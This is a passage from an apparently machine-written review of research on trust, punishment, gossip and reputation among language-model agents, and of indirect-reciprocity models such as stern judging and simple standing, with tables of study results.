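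Their counts only partly support this. They also cite the setting with less time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived more often there. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types and in four of the eight baseline runs. If hiding the types made no difference, there would still be a 14% chance that the eight runs where universal agents survived included all four with hidden types.

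In the same experiment, a larger model, GPT-5, inferred the agents' types from their behavior with about 89% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This is encouraging for judges with a long record to study, but there were only four types, and each agent had instructions to act according to its type. An agent trying to hide its ethics would be harder to classify.

### Rating a partner after a conversation

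Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, tested whether shared values lead to trust. They gave each agent one of ten values, such as tradition, universalism or hedonism, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Pairs of agents discussed hobbies or made a joint decision about housing, then rated their trust in each other. The agents ran on Gemini, the model that had followed its assigned values most closely in a preliminary test. Average trust, where the scores for individual pairings ranged from 1 to 5, was:

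| Similarity of values | English, housing | English, hobbies | Japanese, housing | Japanese, hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Closely related | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Low | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In English, trust fell steeply as values diverged. The effect was much weaker in Japanese, and agents with dissimilar values trusted each other slightly more than those in the medium group when the conversations were about hobbies. Agents that valued universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity or security generally formed more trusting pairs.

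These ratings followed a conversation in which no agent could let its partner down. Tennant and colleagues' agents had the opposite limitation, since they saw moves but could not talk. The model may also have reproduced what its training data contains about human friendship instead of assessing whether a particular partner was reliable.

An agent that trusts others for being similar also has to measure similarity correctly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this by telling language-model agents how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. The effect on cooperation varied drastically between models. When the agents had to judge similarity themselves from another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated it high. An agent with this bias could trust a partner whose ethics differ sharply from its own.

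### Punishment and gossip

Language models can be more likely than people to punish unfairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the odds of punishing an unfair split were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for humans, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment rose sharply when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, and cost generally had less effect on it.

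Allowing agents to punish one another does not necessarily improve their conduct. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, whereas contributions by language-model agents fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

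Agents may also ignore evidence about a partner unless prompted to consider it. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found in an experiment that GPT-4o agents trusted partners equally regardless of the partners' history of punishing others, unless the prompt told the agents to consider that history. This supports making judgment an explicit step, even for agents that can already reason in words.

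Gossip can provide that step. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which a donor can give up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favor. The recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Donors become recipients in the next round, so a donor with a good reputation may receive b one round later. If donors value the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, helping is worthwhile when γb is at least c.

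Eight language models played this game to maximize their own long-term gains. Without gossip, six of them never helped, and the most cooperative helped 36% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. Zhu and colleagues then added a silent agent that always refused to help. Agents running on reasoning models criticized it in 92.2% of their encounters, and both these agents and those running on other models helped it far less often than they helped one another. By contrast, the deontological agents in the earlier experiment kept rewarding an exploiter.

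But their good conduct depended on the incentives. When the agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, those using reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when gossip was possible. An observer who saw only the open-ended game could easily have mistaken their behavior for kindness.

Gossip can also affect the choice of partner. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reputation system in which language-model agents can cut ties with disreputable partners. The cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated the exploiters, and agents preferred to pass on positive gossip.

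The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment all had the same aim, so they had little reason to disagree about what deserved criticism, but they still needed a shared way to express it. When a 0 or 1 replaced the written messages and the agents weren't told which number meant approval, cooperation dropped sharply for most of the models.

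## Reputation when observers judge by different rules

The donors in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment helped strangers because a good reputation would bring them help later. Evolutionary game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. In their models, observers use simple fixed rules to decide who is good, so researchers can trace how two observers come to disagree about someone and how the disagreement affects cooperation.

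Most of the models use the same game as that experiment, the donation game, in which a donor who helps loses c and the recipient gains b. Other players observe the donor's choice and label the donor good or bad. Some players, called discriminators, help only recipients they consider good. They compete with players who always help and players who never do, and over time players tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

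### Four verdicts on one refusal

Suppose Little John refuses to help the Sheriff of Nottingham, whom everyone considers bad. Little John's new reputation depends on the observers' rule:

| Rule | If he refuses | If he helps | Idea behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good | Only the act counts |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Nothing done to a bad person counts against the donor |
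| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad people should get no help |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Any dealing with a bad person taints the donor |

Under all four rules, helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* compares these rules with a fifth, "staying", under which Little John would keep the reputation he had before he met the sheriff.

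Image scoring gives donors a reason not to punish anyone. If Little John refuses to help the sheriff, he loses his own good name, so he does better to help, and the sheriff benefits. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules without this weakness among all those that use two labels and consider at most the act and the reputations of donor and recipient. Eight of these, the "leading eight", sustain cooperation, including simple standing and stern judging. *Stern-Judging*, the paper that named the latter rule, attributes the rule's success to its clarity. Every encounter has one good move and one bad one, and anyone can regain a good name in a single move.

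The search assumed that reputations are public. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, a central authority judges each act and the whole population adopts its verdict. The authority can make mistakes, but everyone shares them, so nobody disagrees. Some recent work keeps this assumption. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, characterize all the stable rules for public reputations. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) replaces imitation with trial-and-error learning, and its agents treat anyone with an unseen reputation as good.

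### How one mistake spreads

Now suppose each observer keeps a private record. Robin, Tuck, Marian and Little John all use stern judging and start by considering one another good.

1. Little John helps Marian, but Tuck mistakes this for a refusal. Tuck alone now considers Little John bad.
2. Marian helps Little John. Robin sees her help a good person, so she stays good in his eyes. Tuck sees her help a bad person, so he now considers her bad too.
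3. Tuck refuses to help Little John. By his own record this is the right thing to do, but Robin and Marian see him refuse a good person, and they now consider him bad.

One misperception has led to disagreements about three people, although everyone applied the same rule correctly. Under simple standing, the second step would cause no disagreement, because Tuck would also still consider Marian good. Under image scoring, observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so a disagreement about Little John cannot lead to disagreements about the people who deal with him.

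The disagreement can end in two camps, each of which considers its own members good and everyone else bad. Under stern judging, this split is permanent unless someone makes another mistake, because each camp sees the other's members helping bad people and refusing to help good ones, and judges both acts as bad. Under simple standing, the camps can reunite because outsiders give credit for any act of help.

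Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), shows that four of the leading eight rules can get stuck in such a split, namely the four under which a bad person who helps another bad person stays bad. A similar split appears in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which models opinions and trust instead of donations. In eight simulated runs with 400 agents each and no built-in bias, the agents separated into two camps that distrusted each other.

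### The cost of private judgment

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018; reprinted in Schmid's thesis) tested the leading eight rules without public reputations. In the main simulations, 50 players each observed 90% of the interactions between others and misperceived 5% of what they saw. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each rule competed separately against players who always helped and players who never did.

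Five of the eight rules sustained no cooperation. The other three produced some, but typically less than 70%.

Stern judging failed because its users could no longer tell other players apart. In a mixed population, they judged 50.0% of one another to be good, along with 50.5% of the players who always helped and 49.5% of those who never did. Users of simple standing recognized helpful players well, but the rule failed because they also judged 31% of the players who never helped to be good. Such a player can gain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player.

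*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) shows that once everybody has adopted simple standing, it can resist invasion if errors are rare enough, whereas stern judging cannot, however rare errors are. A lenient rule may therefore sustain cooperation even if it could not have established it among people who never help.

Schmid's thesis also tested random leniency, in which players sometimes gave a good label where their rule required a bad one. This lowered cooperation under all eight rules, because players forgave privately and so created new disagreements. Occasionally helping a recipient they considered bad lowered cooperation less, and sometimes raised it slightly, because others could observe the help.

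### Scores instead of labels

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two labels with a score from −5 to +5. Each good verdict adds a point and each bad one subtracts a point, and a player with a score of 0 or more counts as good. If Tuck's score for Little John is 4 and Tuck misperceives one of Little John's acts as bad, the score drops to 3. Tuck still considers him good and still helps him, so the mistake doesn't spread.

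With the same costs, error rate and population size as before, the share of the time that the population used each rule changed as follows:

| Rule | Two labels | Scores from −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% | Over 80% |
| L1 (unnamed) | 30% | Over 80% |
| Staying | 24% | Over 80% |
| Judging | 50%, without cooperation | Almost 70% |
| Stern judging, simple standing and two others | 0.5% or less | Still rare |

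Cooperation reached almost 90% under the first three rules and stayed above 80% when observers misperceived one act in ten. The last four rules all reward a bad player for refusing to help another bad player, a flaw that scores cannot fix. Schmid and colleagues call such rules "gullible".

Schmid and colleagues found the most cooperation when the reputation scale had a medium number of ranks. On a longer scale, a player with a score of 5 who stops helping can collect five bad verdicts and still count as good, so others keep wasting help on them. Under consistent standing, even moving from two ranks to three cut the rule's share from 89% to 46%.

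### Gossip and shared verdicts

Another remedy is to make observers agree. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares public and private reputations in a single model and concludes that the stability of cooperation depends on how strongly observers' opinions correlate. If those opinions are statistically independent, no rule that makes help depend on reputation can be stable against every alternative.

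Suppose Alice must decide whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Only Charlie's opinion of Bob matters for Alice's future reputation, and if opinions are independent, her own opinion of Bob tells her nothing about Charlie's. She therefore gains nothing by distinguishing between good and bad recipients. In simplified form, her long-run payoff is:

```
payoff = (b × r − c) × p + constant
```

Here p is how often Alice helps, and r is how much more often others help her in return. She should always help if b × r is greater than c and never help if it is smaller. Under stern judging, the formulas give r = 0 because half of the observers consider any given recipient good, so helping improves Alice's reputation with them and damages it equally with the other half.

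Gossip makes players' opinions of one another more alike. In Murase and Hilbe's version, one player's opinion of somebody repeatedly replaces another player's. Opinions range from independent, when there is no gossip, to public, when gossip is endless. A population that agrees on a mistaken opinion of someone can cooperate better than one in which half the members are right about that person.

### Groups with their own views

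Gossip often stays within a group. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) divides a large population into groups whose members agree on everyone's reputation. Players still interact with people in every group. Donors who intend to help fail 2% of the time, and groups assign the wrong reputation 2% of the time.

With a single group of discriminators, cooperation exceeds 90% under both stern judging and simple standing. With two equal groups that both use stern judging, cooperation falls to 71%. Each group considers 97% of its own members good but only 47% of the other group's. With three or more groups, cooperation falls further and eventually collapses. When two groups use simple standing instead, each considers 90% of the other's members good.

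The result changes when groups with different rules compete for members. If one of two equal groups uses stern judging and the other uses simple standing, the lenient group considers 83% of the stern group good, while the stern group considers only 75% of the lenient group good. The stern group therefore receives more help than it gives. When help is unreturned, the donor loses c and the other side gains b, so the stern group has an average payoff advantage of (b + c) × (0.83 − 0.75). Players who want a higher payoff switch to the stern group, which can take over even if it starts as a minority.

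This advantage depends on members sharing one view. When Kessinger and colleagues let every player judge privately, stern judging did badly, and simple standing beat the other rules over a range of benefits.

Groups can also protect cooperation by dealing mostly with their own members. In one example, strong insularity kept cooperation stable under stern judging with as many as five groups. But the model predicts that insularity will keep growing unless dealing with outsiders is more beneficial. Cooperation then survives because the groups avoid each other, although they still disagree.

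### Language models as observers

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which rules language models apply in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They gave 21 models, all now superseded, a set of 43,200 prompts in which someone helps or refuses to help a person with a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad people but differed over refusing them, which placed these models between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

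Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players with public reputations, a benefit five times the cost and error rates of 1%. Average cooperation was about 96% under rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. With private reputations, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgments resembled image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but did so with both public and private reputations.

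When told to maximize cooperation, all the models tested moved toward image scoring, which works well when reputations are private but poorly when they are public. Nearly all the models also judged the same act differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by the names, so even observers running on the same model could disagree.

### What carries over to ethical agents

In Cointe and colleagues' judgment process, many verdicts depend on ordinary facts. If Robin is wrong about whether Peter is poor, he misjudges Little John's gift, but the mistake does not spread to other judgments. A mistake can spread when a moral rule refers to somebody's moral standing. Under their sample rule about honesty toward liars, for example, judges who disagree about whether somebody is a liar may also disagree about people who deal with that person. A rule against trusting agents with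 a poor image would have the same effect if judges applied it to one another.

Ethical images are already graded, which gives them some of the protection against misperception that scores give. After 30 equally weighted acts, one misperception changes an image by only about 0.03. But grading does not reduce disagreement that comes from different ethics. Robin and the sheriff would become more certain of their opposing views of Little John as they saw more of him.

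Gossip is also riskier for agents that disagree about ethics. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren et al., 2025) describes a reputation system in which each language-model agent evaluates others by its own values and preferences before deciding whether to gossip about them. A listener with different values could adopt a judgment it would never have reached itself. Agents could instead share what they saw. A public record of acts, like the trades on the simulated stock market, corrects misperceptions and lets each agent judge those acts by its own ethics.

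The comparison has limits, because the donation game has only one kind of act and doesn't model its players' reasons. Little John might refuse to help the sheriff as a punishment, out of greed, or because he has no money left. Under stern judging, he earns a good reputation in all three cases. In Cointe and colleagues' model, a judge who knew Little John's beliefs, desires and principles could tell these cases apart.

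"Good" in these models means little more than "deserves help", and a rule succeeds if it benefits its users or keeps people cooperating. Agents switch from simple standing to stern judging because the stern group receives more help than it gives. That imbalance would give an agent with explicit principles no moral reason to switch, and the agent might even count it against the stern group.
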